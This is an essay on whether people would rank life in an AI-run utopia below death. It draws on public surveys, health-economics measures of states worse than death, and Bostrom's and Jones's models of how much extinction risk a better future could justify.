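The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults to judge possible reasons for building superhuman AI, defined as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Sixty-six percent called "creating abundance and eliminating scarcity" a good reason and 13% called it a bad one, while 58% called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason and 22% called it a bad one. An earlier question, about AI that only matches human experts, listed curing diseases without mentioning aging or death, and 83% called that a good reason. Some people evidently want to end illness but not aging or death.

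Of the same people, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until it is shown to be safe and controllable, including 30% who said never. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and people read in its questionnaire that critics warn of extreme risks. But opposition was even stronger in leogao's poll, where 75% called building superintelligent AI a bad idea and 6% called it a good one.

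None of this means that people rank U below P. Building superintelligence might lead to U or to everybody's death, and someone who would much like to live in U can still oppose building it if she thinks the risk of death is too high. The opposition may also reflect a general distrust of AI. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and only 9% were more excited than concerned, while 71% expected it to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

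### The ranking nobody has asked for

No survey described here asks people to rank utopia, present life and death together, and there doesn't seem to be one elsewhere. leogao's robot question comes closest to comparing U with P, but it leaves out disease and AI control of the main institutions. The questions about lifespan compare a later death with an even later one. People who want to live to 79 or who turn down eternal life aren't asking to die now, and they may be very happy with an ordinary life.

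We therefore don't know how many people would rather die than live in U. It could be almost nobody. We also couldn't work out exactly how many people rank present life first, death second and utopia last (P > D > U) by combining separate surveys. Suppose 90% of people in one survey preferred present life to death, and 20% in another preferred death to utopia. Up to half of that 20% could also prefer death to present life, so the share who rank P > D > U could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people both questions.

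The surveys would also have to describe U in the same words to everyone, and say whether people can leave and whether respondents are choosing for themselves or for humanity. The surveys on longer life suggest that each of these details could change the answers a good deal. The answers would still be guesses about a life people might later adapt to.

The questionnaire for Study 1 of Hornsey et al. (2018) also contained questions about euthanasia, but they belonged to a separate project. The published results don't compare death with the ideal lives that people had chosen.

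## How health researchers measure states worse than death

Health researchers routinely ask people whether they would rather die than live with a serious illness, though nobody seems to have asked the public the same question about living in utopia. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses the answers about illness to judge whether a new treatment is worth its price. On the usual scale, a year in full health is worth 1 and being dead is worth 0. *Drop Dead* (2020), a paper from the Office of Health Economics, points out that any state worse than being dead must then have a negative value.

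Researchers using the standard gamble find these values by offering people lotteries. In time trade-off, another widely used method, they ask people how many years of life they would give up.

The states usually come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its newer version has five levels for each area, from no problems to extreme problems, so it can describe 3,125 states. Each state has a five-digit code, with one digit per area. Someone in state 44113, for example, has severe problems with walking and washing, no trouble with usual activities, no pain, and moderate anxiety or depression.

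### Trading years of life

Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, tested the current form of the method on 121 people in Rotterdam. An interviewer asks each person to choose between two lives that start now:

- Life A is *x* years in full health, followed by death.
- Life B is ten years in the state, followed by death.

The interviewer starts with *x* at 10 healthy years and changes it until the two lives seem equally good. Ten years in the state, each with value *v*, are then worth *x* healthy years, so *v* = *x*/10. A woman who finds seven healthy years as good as ten years in state 44113 would give up three years of life to be free of its problems, so she values the state at 0.7, the median answer in Rotterdam.

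If she would rather die now than spend ten years in a state, even *x* = 0 is not low enough. The interviewer then adds ten healthy years, called lead time, to the start of Life B, which becomes ten years in full health followed by ten years in the state. Life A is again *x* healthy years. Suppose she now finds six healthy years as good as Life B. Then

6 = 10 + 10*v*, so *v* = (6 − 10)/10 = −0.4.

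She would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones that come after them.

An older version of the question asked people to choose between dying immediately and spending some years in the state followed by some in full health. If someone needs nine and a half healthy years to make up for six months in the state, a year in that state is worth −19. *Lead versus lag-time trade-off variants* attributes such extreme values to changing both lengths of time at once. Researchers then rescaled them to a minimum of −1, using rules that Janssen and colleagues call arbitrary.

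With ten years of lead time, no value can fall below −1, because respondents can give up at most ten healthy years. This limit comes from the question, and some people would rate a state lower. *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods*, a study of mental well-being, describes a participant who had experienced mental illness and would not live in the worst state no matter how many good years came first, so its value for her was minus infinity.

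The method also makes two assumptions that might not hold for utopia (U). It assumes that the ratio stays the same at any length, so someone who equates seven healthy years with ten years in a state would also equate 35 with 50. On Williams's view, ten years in U might be delightful but a thousand dreadful, so an answer about ten years would be a poor guide to the value of a thousand. The method also assumes that healthy years are just as good whatever follows them. A man who knows he will spend his sixties in agony may not enjoy his fifties, and his dread would make the agony look worse than it is.

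People also find the task hard. In earlier trials, held in groups or online, many gave even mild states a value of exactly zero, which means as bad as death. People in the online trial spent a median of 17 seconds on each state, compared with 68 seconds in the Rotterdam interviews. Even in Rotterdam, 60% had difficulty deciding exactly where the two lives became equal. A quick online poll comparing U with death would probably produce many careless answers too.

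### How many states fall below zero

Researchers combine people's answers into a value set, a list of values for every state. The newest British set is based on 1,200 interviews covering 102 states, and a statistical model supplied the values for the others (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026, *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*). NICE has used this set since 27 August 2026. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) gives the set's lowest value as −0.567, which means that ten years in the worst state would cancel out almost six years in full health.

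| Value set | Lowest value | States below zero |
|---|---|---|
| UK, early 1990s, three levels | −0.594 | 84 of 243 (34.6%) |
| England, 2018, five levels | −0.285 | 159 of 3,125 (5.1%) |
| UK, 2026, five levels | −0.567 | Roughly 13% (estimate) |
| US, three levels | −0.109 | 10 of 243 (4.1%) |
| US, five levels | −0.573 | 620 of 3,125 (19.8%) |

The American figures come from *EQ-5D-5L measurement properties are superior to EQ-5D-3L across the continuum of health*, and the first two British shares come from *Valuing health‐related quality of life*. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) gives an average value of 0.322 and a variance of 0.084 for the new set. The 13% estimate is based on those two numbers and the assumption that the values follow a bell curve. The same approximation gives 33% for the 1990s set, close to the true figure.

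Moving from three levels to five reduced the share of negative states in Britain and raised it in America, so these shares depend on more than how bad the illnesses are. Some of the change may reflect what people care about. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* notes that anxiety, depression and problems with usual activities now count for relatively more than they did thirty years ago, and problems with walking and self-care for less. But the questionnaire and the interviews also changed, and NICE never adopted the 2018 set because independent reviewers had concerns about the data, according to its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026). It is therefore hard to tell how much the public's views have changed.

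The setting also affects how many health states are valued as worse than death. *Does context matter?* describes an experiment in which 12.2% of states came out worse than dead in the UK when the question gave no setting. The share doubled to 24.6% when the question specified palliative care, with three months to live and limited support. It rose from 15.5% to 32.5% in Australia and from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland. The health problems were the same, so people must have been responding to the circumstances. Someone who pictures U as a well-run nursing home could rank it below death for similar reasons.

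The share of health states with negative values is different from the share of people in those states. Only 1.2% of the adults in a 2017 English survey were in a health state with a negative value in the new set, although the survey left out people in care homes. An average value also doesn't show how many people would rather be dead. In Rotterdam, a state that included extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression had an average value of −0.104, but the median was 0, so at least half of those interviewed did not rank it below death. Similarly, the average value of U could be well above zero even if a sizeable minority preferred death.

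Averages of the negative answers alone are even more misleading. They hardly fall as the states get worse, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people can't tell one terrible state from another. *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation* (Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier, 2022) proposes that people start to prefer death at different levels of severity. Suppose one person rates a bad state at −0.6 and nobody else puts it below zero. She then rates a worse state at −0.8, and two more people rate it at −0.1. The average negative answer rises from −0.6 to −0.33, although all three think the second state is worse.

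The EQ-5D has no question about memory or thinking, so it leaves out some of the states that people dread most. In *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, 53.6% of those asked about adults could think of a condition so bad that they would choose immediate death. Most described a vegetative state or severe brain damage.

### What seriously ill patients say

Most of the people in these studies are imagining illnesses they don't have. For *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016), Emily Rubin and three colleagues put similar questions to people who were already very ill. They interviewed 180 patients aged 60 or older in a Philadelphia hospital, all with advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease. The patients rated each condition they were asked about on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death".

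According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 68.9% of the patients surveyed thought bowel and bladder incontinence was as bad as death or worse. The figure was 67.2% for needing a breathing tube to live and 53.9% for needing care around the clock. But more than 70% thought living in a wheelchair was somewhat or much better than death.

These percentages include patients who chose "neither better nor worse than death", and so had no reason to prefer dying. Rubin herself, in CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, doubts that most seriously ill people would rather die than become incontinent. Some patients may have pictured a single inconvenience and others a general decline. Each question also named only one problem, which encourages a "focusing effect", the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one is thinking about. Most of the patients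 did not currently have the conditions they were judging.

People who called a state worse than death may also not have meant it literally. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss* makes this point about people who say this about losing all mental capacities, since they don't necessarily want doctors to let such patients die.

In a smaller study of what makes such conditions so bad, Catherine Auriemma and her colleagues interviewed 29 seriously ill older people living at home. The most common themes were being a burden on loved ones and being unable to keep up human connections (Sage Palliative Medicine, 2022). U would greatly ease the first problem, because a man who needed help could have it without his daughter giving up her job. It might not help people keep up human connections, and some people fear that it would make this harder.

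The figure for round-the-clock care is the most relevant one here to people who would hate to be looked after by machines. It is still not very relevant, because those patients were imagining being too ill to wash or dress themselves, while the people in U are healthy.

### Why people inside a condition rate it higher

People who live with a disability often rate their lives more highly than outsiders do. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* summarises a 1999 study by Albrecht and Devlieger in which 54.3% of people with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. In another study, more than 70% of stroke survivors called their health good or excellent, though most still had some disability.

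These answers don't put the conditions on the same scale as death. Someone can call her life good and still be willing to give up three years out of ten to be cured. People who found a condition unbearable are also less likely to be alive and willing to talk to a researcher. Studies that compare valuations directly have less consistent results. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* describes one meta-analysis that found no significant difference between patients' valuations and the public's, and a newer, larger one that suggested a difference. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that most of the apparent gap came from how researchers measured it. A real gap seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

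If patients do value their conditions more highly than outsiders do, the outsiders may be bad at predicting what life with those conditions is like. A sighted man asked about blindness thinks about not seeing, and probably doesn't think about having lunch with his brother, which he would enjoy about as much if he were blind. He may picture the terrible first month rather than the tenth year. *Adaptation and illness severity* adds that healthy people underestimate how well they would adapt.

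Adaptation is a change in the person while the condition stays the same. A patient may learn new ways of doing things or come to value other activities more. *Whom should we ask?* includes the suggestion that some patients arrive at a "more insightful" idea of health. Serious illness may also make small frustrations, such as a missed train, less upsetting.

But she may instead have lowered her standards. *Whom should we ask?* describes one form of this, "heightened stoicism", in which people base their happiness only on what they think they can still achieve. A pianist who loses the use of her hands may be content because she has discovered composing, or because she has made herself stop wanting music. She might give the same high rating in either case, but most people would feel sorrier for her in the second.

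Another possible explanation is that patients use words differently. For example, "good" may mean "good for someone my age with my illness". *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* cites research suggesting that this can't be the main explanation. Time trade-off partly avoids the problem, because seven years is the same length for everybody.

People who have recovered would be particularly useful to ask, because they have lived with the condition and no longer need to console themselves about it. If they still say that their lives with it were good, stoicism becomes a less likely explanation.

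NICE values health states by the public's judgments, not patients' own, so ten more years in a state worth −0.4 count as a loss of four healthy years, even if the patient loves being alive. Schneider (2021) objects in *The QALY is ableist* that patients usually consider such lives well worth living. A person who opposed U for everybody because she would rather be dead than live there would similarly be judging for people who might be happy in it.

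### Time trade-off for utopia

An interviewer could use the same method for U by replacing full health with present life (P). If a woman finds four years of present life as good as ten years in U, then U is worth 0.4 to her on a scale where P is 1 and death is 0. If she would rather die now than spend ten years in U, the interviewer can ask her to value ten years of present life followed by ten in U. If she finds that only as good as seven years of present life, U is worth −0.3 to her.

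As with the standard gamble, the interviewer would have to rule out leaving U. The interviewer also couldn't assume which option was best. In the study of mental well-being, the researchers put full mental well-being at the top of the scale, but one participant disliked the idea of it. The task failed because she valued some of the supposedly worse states above 1. The same would happen if the interviewer put P at the top for someone who prefers U, or the reverse.

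Researchers could measure a judgment that U is worse than death, but the judgment might not last. A person imagining U is likely to think about machines and the end of work, and to forget food, weather and family, which might be much the same as now. This focusing effect could exaggerate U's appeal as easily as its horror. If U resembles disability in this respect, many people who rank it below death would change their minds after living there for a few years.

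Suppose the woman gave U a value of −0.3 because she needs to be needed, and after five years there she gives it 0.9. She may have discovered that her friends always wanted her company more than her help, in which case her first answer rested on a mistake about what U would be like. Or she may have stopped caring whether anyone needs her, as the second pianist stopped caring about music. Her first answer could then have been right about what U would do to the things she valued.

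The interviewer can't tell these cases apart from the two numbers alone, so he would have to ask her what she now thinks of her old reasons. If she still wants to be needed and can say who needs her, she has probably made a discovery. If she can no longer see why being needed mattered, that looks more like a loss, though people also outgrow wishes that were never good for them. Her contentment would be harder to interpret than a patient's if the AI had designed her surroundings to produce it, as the AI in Yudkowsky's story did.

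## Models that trade a risk of death for a better future

The woman who valued ten years in utopia (U) at four years of present life (P) gave each year in U a quality weight of 0.4. Philosophers and economists use such weights to model whether superintelligent AI is worth building if it might kill everyone. The models use a person's values to calculate the largest risk of death she should accept for a better future.

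Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Opponents often compare it to Russian roulette, but doing nothing isn't safe either, since everyone now alive is going to die and about 170,000 people do so every day. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, a restriction philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for later work.

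### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

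(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 97%.

A 97% chance of dying today and a 3% chance of living 1,400 more years give an average of 42 years, slightly more than 40.

The general version has four more quantities. The yearly risk of dying is *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after a successful launch, and the quality weight of a year is *q*₀ before and *q*₁ after. Someone with a constant yearly risk *m* lives 1/*m* years on average, so her life is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ without the launch and (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ with it. The launch is better for her if

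*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Suppose superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to cure. Then *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/60. If a year is as good after the launch as before, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If a year is twice as good, it is 1 − 40/120, or 67%. So the quality of life after the launch affects the acceptable risk much more when the gain in years is small. In the 1,400-year case, the same doubling only raises the limit from 97.1% to 98.6%.

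In that case, people's values make very little difference to the result. At zero risk, launching is better whenever a year in U is worth more than 40/1400, or 1/35, of a present year. The woman with the weight of 0.4 prefers a year of P to a year of U, but 1,400 years at 0.4 are worth 560 present years to her. By this formula, she should rank U far above P and accept up to a 93% risk of death to get there. Even someone who would swap 34 years in U for one present year should choose U if there is no risk.

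This extrapolates too far from an answer about ten years. Like time trade-off, the formula gives every year the same weight, so it can't represent a life that gets worse as it goes on.

Bostrom's model also can't represent people who would rather die than live in U, because it assumes that both weights are positive. Suppose a man gives U a weight of −0.3 and can't leave. A successful launch would be as bad for him as losing 420 present years, so he should refuse at any risk, including zero. If somebody launched superintelligence anyway, the man would have a selfish reason to hope that it killed him. Putting −0.3 into the formula wrongly gives *x* < 1.10, which would permit every risk, because dividing an inequality by a negative number should reverse it.

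Averaging obscures the people who give U a negative weight. If 10% of the population gave U a weight of −0.3 and everyone else gave it 1, the average weight would be 0.87 and the highest acceptable risk would still be almost 97%.

### When later years count for less

Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them, and Bostrom doubts that a $10,000 bonus would persuade them. He therefore assumes that each extra year adds less value than the one before, and models this by raising a person's total years to the power 0.74, a figure he takes from studies of how people value length of life. A life twice as long is then only 1.67 times as good. Someone with these values would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40% risk of death to double her remaining years, which still seems like more risk than most people would take.

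He also considers discounting, which means caring less about a year because it is further away. At 3% a year, a year 23 years from now counts about half as much as this one. A life expectancy of 40 years is then worth about 18 present years, and one of 1,400 years about 33. Even an endless life would be worth only slightly more.

Applying these changes to the choice between launching now and never gives the following limits.

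| How later years count | Highest acceptable risk if a year in U is as good as one in P | Highest acceptable risk if it is twice as good | Weight at which U equals P, with no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 97% | 99% | 0.03 |
| Diminishing value | 93% | 96% | 0.03 |
| 3% discount | 44% | 72% | 0.56 |
| Both | 35% | 61% | 0.56 |

Diminishing value makes people more cautious about gambling but doesn't change which option they rank first, whereas discounting can. The woman with the weight of 0.4 should now refuse even a perfectly safe launch, because 0.4 is below 0.56.

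The models' conclusions therefore depend heavily on whether it is reasonable to discount future years of life, which philosophers dispute. Impatience is a poor reason to discount them. A better reason is that a person may expect to have little in common with who they will be in 900 years, though nothing suggests that the value of a year of life should fall by exactly 3% annually.

### Waiting for a safer launch

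A patient can sometimes postpone an operation until a better surgeon arrives. Bostrom therefore lets the risk of disaster fall over time as researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to launch, ignoring quality and discounting, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years from now,

or immediately if the part in square brackets is 1 or less.

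Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% of its current level each year. The best time to launch is in 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32%. Waiting another year after that would reduce the risk by about 1.6 percentage points, but it would also give each person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, which matters in the 68% of cases where the launch would have succeeded. The benefit and the harm roughly cancel, so further waiting doesn't help.

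If later years count for 3% less each year, the best delay rises from 8.8 years to about 15, because centuries of extra life lose most of their value. But if life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to less than six years. Discounting makes a person less willing to risk her present life, but also less willing to wait for a better one. If extra life has diminishing value, the best delay gets longer again.

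As U gets better, further improvements have less and less effect on the date. With the 3% discount, the best policy is to wait while the risk is above about 52%, even if U is infinitely good. If U is that good, only arriving alive matters, and a short wait improves the chance of that while the risk is falling quickly. A person could therefore think U is a thousand times better than P and still want a delay.

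In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest just after a powerful system exists, when researchers can study it directly. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes, and he doesn't think the models by themselves support any policy.

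### The old and the young

The 40 years is an average, and people with less to lose should accept a higher risk. With the 3% discount and no difference in quality, the highest acceptable risk is about 87% for someone who expects to live five more years and 34% for someone who expects to live sixty. People whose lives are bad now should also accept a higher risk. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally want an earlier launch than the healthy and comfortable.

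He thinks this matters for policy if we give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, a view called prioritarianism. The worst off gain most from a successful launch, and many of them won't live long enough to see a safer one. But if a hasty launch failed, they would lose whatever time they have left, and a poor woman of thirty may value that time very highly.

By contrast, on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer is no great benefit. This view suits people like Frienby, who was content for everyone to die within about a century. The extra 1,330 years would then be worth almost nothing, so U would have to rank above P on quality. A hasty launch would also risk depriving the young of their seventy years, while the old would already have had theirs.

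Bostrom suspects that people who hold this view confuse old age with illness, loneliness and lost independence, which U would cure or ease. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or older would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that many people don't regard the years after seventy as worthless, but it doesn't show that they would want hundreds more.

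### Money has a ceiling

Most of the prize in Bostrom's model is extra time. The economist Charles Jones began with money. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the next year, imagines that AI will either make consumption per person grow by 10% a year instead of 2% or kill everyone. He sets the value of death at zero and writes the value of a year in which a person consumes *c* as

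u(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*)/(1 − *γ*),

or *ū* + log *c* when *γ* is 1. Here *γ* is the curvature, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The constant *ū* is there because the other term is negative when *γ* is above 1, so without it death would be better than any life. Jones chooses *ū* to fit a typical American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year.

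If *γ* = 2 and average consumption today is set to 1, then *ū* is 7 and a year of present life is worth 7 − 1 = 6. A year is worth 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.99 if it rises a hundredfold, but no amount of wealth can raise its value above 7. If consumption would otherwise stay the same, a person should accept a risk of death of at most 1 − 6/7, about 14%, in return for infinite wealth. At *γ* = 1 there is no ceiling, because each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain death.

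Jones accounts for the 2% growth that would happen without AI, which makes people more cautious. His limits on the acceptable risk are as follows.

| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones also tried a version in which people choose how long to run the AI, at a 1% risk of extinction for each year of 10% growth. With *γ* at 1, they should run it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three risk of killing everybody. With *γ* at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start at all at either value of *γ*. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures to illustrate the trade-off, so the results show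 how sensitive the answer is to these assumptions, not what anyone should do.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because the ceiling doesn't apply to them. Jones starts with a yearly death rate of 1%, or a life expectancy of 100 years, and discounts the future by another 1% a year. Future years are then worth 1/0.02, or 50 present ones. If AI halves the death rate, they are worth 1/0.015, or about 67. Even without higher incomes, that justifies a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25%. Jones calls the size of this effect a surprise in *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

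The acceptable risk also depends on how much a person consumes. With *γ* at 2 and no growth without AI, someone who consumes half the average should accept a risk of up to 29% for infinite wealth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only up to 7%. Jones likewise expects poor people to be more willing to gamble than rich ones.

His model assumes that AI changes how much people consume and how long they live, but nothing else that makes life good. Suppose a nurse with average consumption and *γ* = 2 would miss being needed, so that the best possible year in U is worth 6 to her instead of 7. Even with infinite wealth, U is then only as good as her present life, and she should accept no risk of death to get it. U would rank below death only if she lost more than the full 7.

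That loss would matter less if she also lived much longer in U, because 6 a year for two hundred years adds up to much more than 6 a year for one hundred. In both models, a person who values long life will usually rank U above P unless she discounts the future heavily or thinks each year in U would be poor.

### A button with a 60% chance of death

One LessWrong user thought that AI would more likely than not kill everyone within twenty years, but also saw some chance of living for billions of years in something close to the best possible world. These odds gave the user an expected lifespan of billions of years. Even so, the user admitted being very scared of pressing a button that had a 60% chance of killing them and a 15% chance of taking them to such a utopia.

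The user didn't say what happens in the other 25% of cases. If the answer is ordinary life, we can set death at 0 and present life at 1 and call the value of utopia *u*. Pressing the button is worth

0.6 × 0 + 0.15 × *u* + 0.25 × 1 = 0.15*u* + 0.25,

and leaving it alone is worth 1. Pressing is better if *u* is above 5. Someone who refuses must therefore think that the whole of life in utopia is worth less than five times as much as the whole of present life. If the other 25% also means death, the figure is 6.7.

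If every year counts equally, a billion years are worth 25 million times as much as 40 years. With Bostrom's version of diminishing value, they are worth about 300,000 times as much, which is still far more than five. With a 3% discount, however, they are worth only 1.8 times as much, so she can consistently refuse unless a year in utopia is at least 2.7 times as good as a year now.

She may also refuse out of caution, as people can in a standard gamble, without thinking utopia is only slightly better than present life. And the user admitted to being afraid but didn't refuse, and a patient may be terrified of an operation that she has good reason to have.

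The same user was also sad about losing the hope of raising a family in a world much like today's. Doing so in a simulation felt less real to them. This hope lowers *u* only if utopia couldn't satisfy it. One reader replied that people could very probably still raise children in a fairly normal way, though this reader also thought superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon.

### What the calculations leave out

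When Bostrom's paper appeared on LessWrong, a critic asked readers to imagine earlier generations using the same reasoning. Suppose that in 1800 someone had built a machine with a 95% chance of killing everybody and a 5% chance of giving them 1,400 years each. People would have gained an average of 70 years, more than most of them could otherwise expect, so by the simplest model they should have switched it on, even though we would then almost certainly never have been born.

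Bostrom replied that he considers the person-affecting view one of several moral views worth considering, not a complete guide to what to do. He pointed out that some of his earlier papers worked out what follows from counting future people. That approach is reasonable, but a reader who cares at all about future people can't treat 97%, or any of the lower figures, as the risk she ought to accept.

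Jones does count future people, and giving them more weight can lower or raise the risk he finds acceptable. When he discounts the future less, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth at *γ* = 2 falls from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't change the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, partly because he holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster. A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* complained that Jones ignores the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues gambles that risk it. Jones acknowledges that he treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of people, and that many people would judge the two differently.

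Bostrom similarly writes in a footnote that the risk could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One reader inferred that if a 97% chance that everybody dies is acceptable, so is a launch that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% a very long life. Most people would find such a launch monstrous, yet it is arguably better than the 97% gamble, since the survivors could have children and carry on much of what people value.

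Bostrom answered that 97% is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, not a risk he calls acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even when the numbers match, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. These are good reasons to distinguish the two launches, but a calculation of life expectancy leaves them out, which was the reader's point.

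Another critic complained that people care about their children, about the world not ending and about living in a world they understand, none of which appears in a sum of healthy years. Bostrom had written about children, and he thinks concern for family could roughly cancel out, because an old woman might accept a later launch for her grandson's sake while he might accept an earlier one for hers. This seems doubtful, because few grandparents would want a healthy boy of eight to run a 30% risk of dying this year so that they could be saved in time. The model also leaves out the grandchildren they hope to have one day.

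On understanding the world, Bostrom replied that AI could explain it better and perhaps make people cleverer, and that most technology is already a mystery to its users. Most people don't understand their phones, but some engineer understands each part. In U there might be important things that no human understands, and AI explanations may not satisfy a person who minds this. Whether she would accept becoming cleverer depends on how much of herself she thinks she would keep.

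Other readers objected that the models include no outcome worse than death. A failed launch might leave people alive under a cruel ruler or a machine that keeps them suffering. If failure in the 1,400-year case always meant 1,400 years of life, each ten times as bad as a present year is good, the highest acceptable risk would be about 9% instead of 97%. Bostrom suggests that the tolerable risk might be higher than in the models because some people might survive a failed launch, but that follows only if the survivors would be glad to be alive.

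Consent is the most difficult point for Haggstrom, who in *Full speed ahead!* calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom writes nothing about it. He thinks requiring unanimous consent would be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but that superintelligence should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He also predicts that an ordinary person, asked what risk of dying in 2030 she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would think the question crazy rather than name a percentage. Some people would surely name one, given how many say they want to live indefinitely in good health, but most Americans want superhuman AI to wait at least until it is shown to be safe.

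Bostrom answered a similar complaint on LessWrong by returning to the analogy of the operation. The patient makes the final decision, he wrote, but someone can still analyse the risks and benefits to help her make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a less convincing one of comparing a launch to surgery, because a patient can refuse an operation, whereas a launch would expose everybody to the risk at once. A vote would be fairer than a decision by one company or government, but it would still expose people who had voted no to the same risk of death. A woman who ranks U last couldn't opt out of the launch, though she might be able to leave U afterwards if it had a working exit.

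## What a ranking shows about values and when it is justified

A woman who votes against a launch because she would rather die than live in utopia (U) has told us how she ranks the two, but not why. She may want to be needed, hate being governed by a machine, or dread living for nine hundred years. She may also share all the values of a neighbour who voted yes but picture U differently. Even when we know her reason, we can still ask whether it is a good one.

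### From a ranking back to reasons

Most decision theorists take a person's preferences as given. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, derive them from which properties of the options matter to her and how she weighs combinations of those properties. She prefers *x* to *y* exactly when she ranks the combination of these properties that *x* has above the combination that *y* has.

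*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2013) gives the example of choosing between cakes. Someone who puts health above sweetness will choose a healthy, unsweetened cake over a sweet, unhealthy one when both properties matter to her, but she will choose the sweet one when only sweetness matters. She weighs the properties the same way both times, and her choice changes because different properties matter to her.

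On this account, two people can disagree about U because they believe different things about it, care about different properties, or weigh the same properties differently. A better description of U can settle a disagreement about the facts. Conversation can also draw a person's attention to something she had overlooked, such as the patients who would recover. Disagreements about weight are harder to resolve, and Dietrich and List leave open whether discussion can change how a person weighs things.

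Working back from a ranking to the reasons for it is much harder. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, when the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model that assumed she cared only about the colour of the cup would predict her choice just as well. We could test that assumption by offering her coffee in a blue cup. We can test rankings of utopias the same way, by changing one feature and seeing whether the person's ranking changes.

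### Two people who would rather die

Irene, a midwife, and Colin, a history teacher, are both forty. They are imagining a version of U that lasts a thousand years, has no exit, leaves people nothing necessary to do, and has an AI government nobody voted for. Both rank present life first, death second and this utopia last (P > D > U). They also agree on the relative distances between the options, since each finds dying now exactly as good as a lottery with a 20% chance of present life and an 80% chance of U. A standard gamble therefore doesn't reveal any difference between them either.

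| Change to U | Irene's ranking | Colin's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | P > D > U | P > D > U |
| People can leave by dying | P > U > D | P > D > U |
| Mothers still need midwives | U > P > D | P > D > U |
| The inhabitants chose the AI government in a free vote | P > D > U | U > P > D |
| Everyone dies at eighty | P > U > D | P > D > U |

Irene wants to be needed. She could enjoy forty years of U as a long holiday, but she expects the centuries after that to be miserable, so she would rank U above death if her life there were shorter or she had a way out. If mothers still needed her, she would rank U first. A vote makes no difference to her, because it would give her nothing to do.

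Colin objects to living under a government that nobody chose. He ranks U first once people have voted for its government, so he must have liked everything else about U. Being allowed to leave doesn't satisfy him, because he would have to submit first. The Roman senator Cato apparently felt much the same in 46 BC, when he killed himself rather than accept Julius Caesar's pardon.

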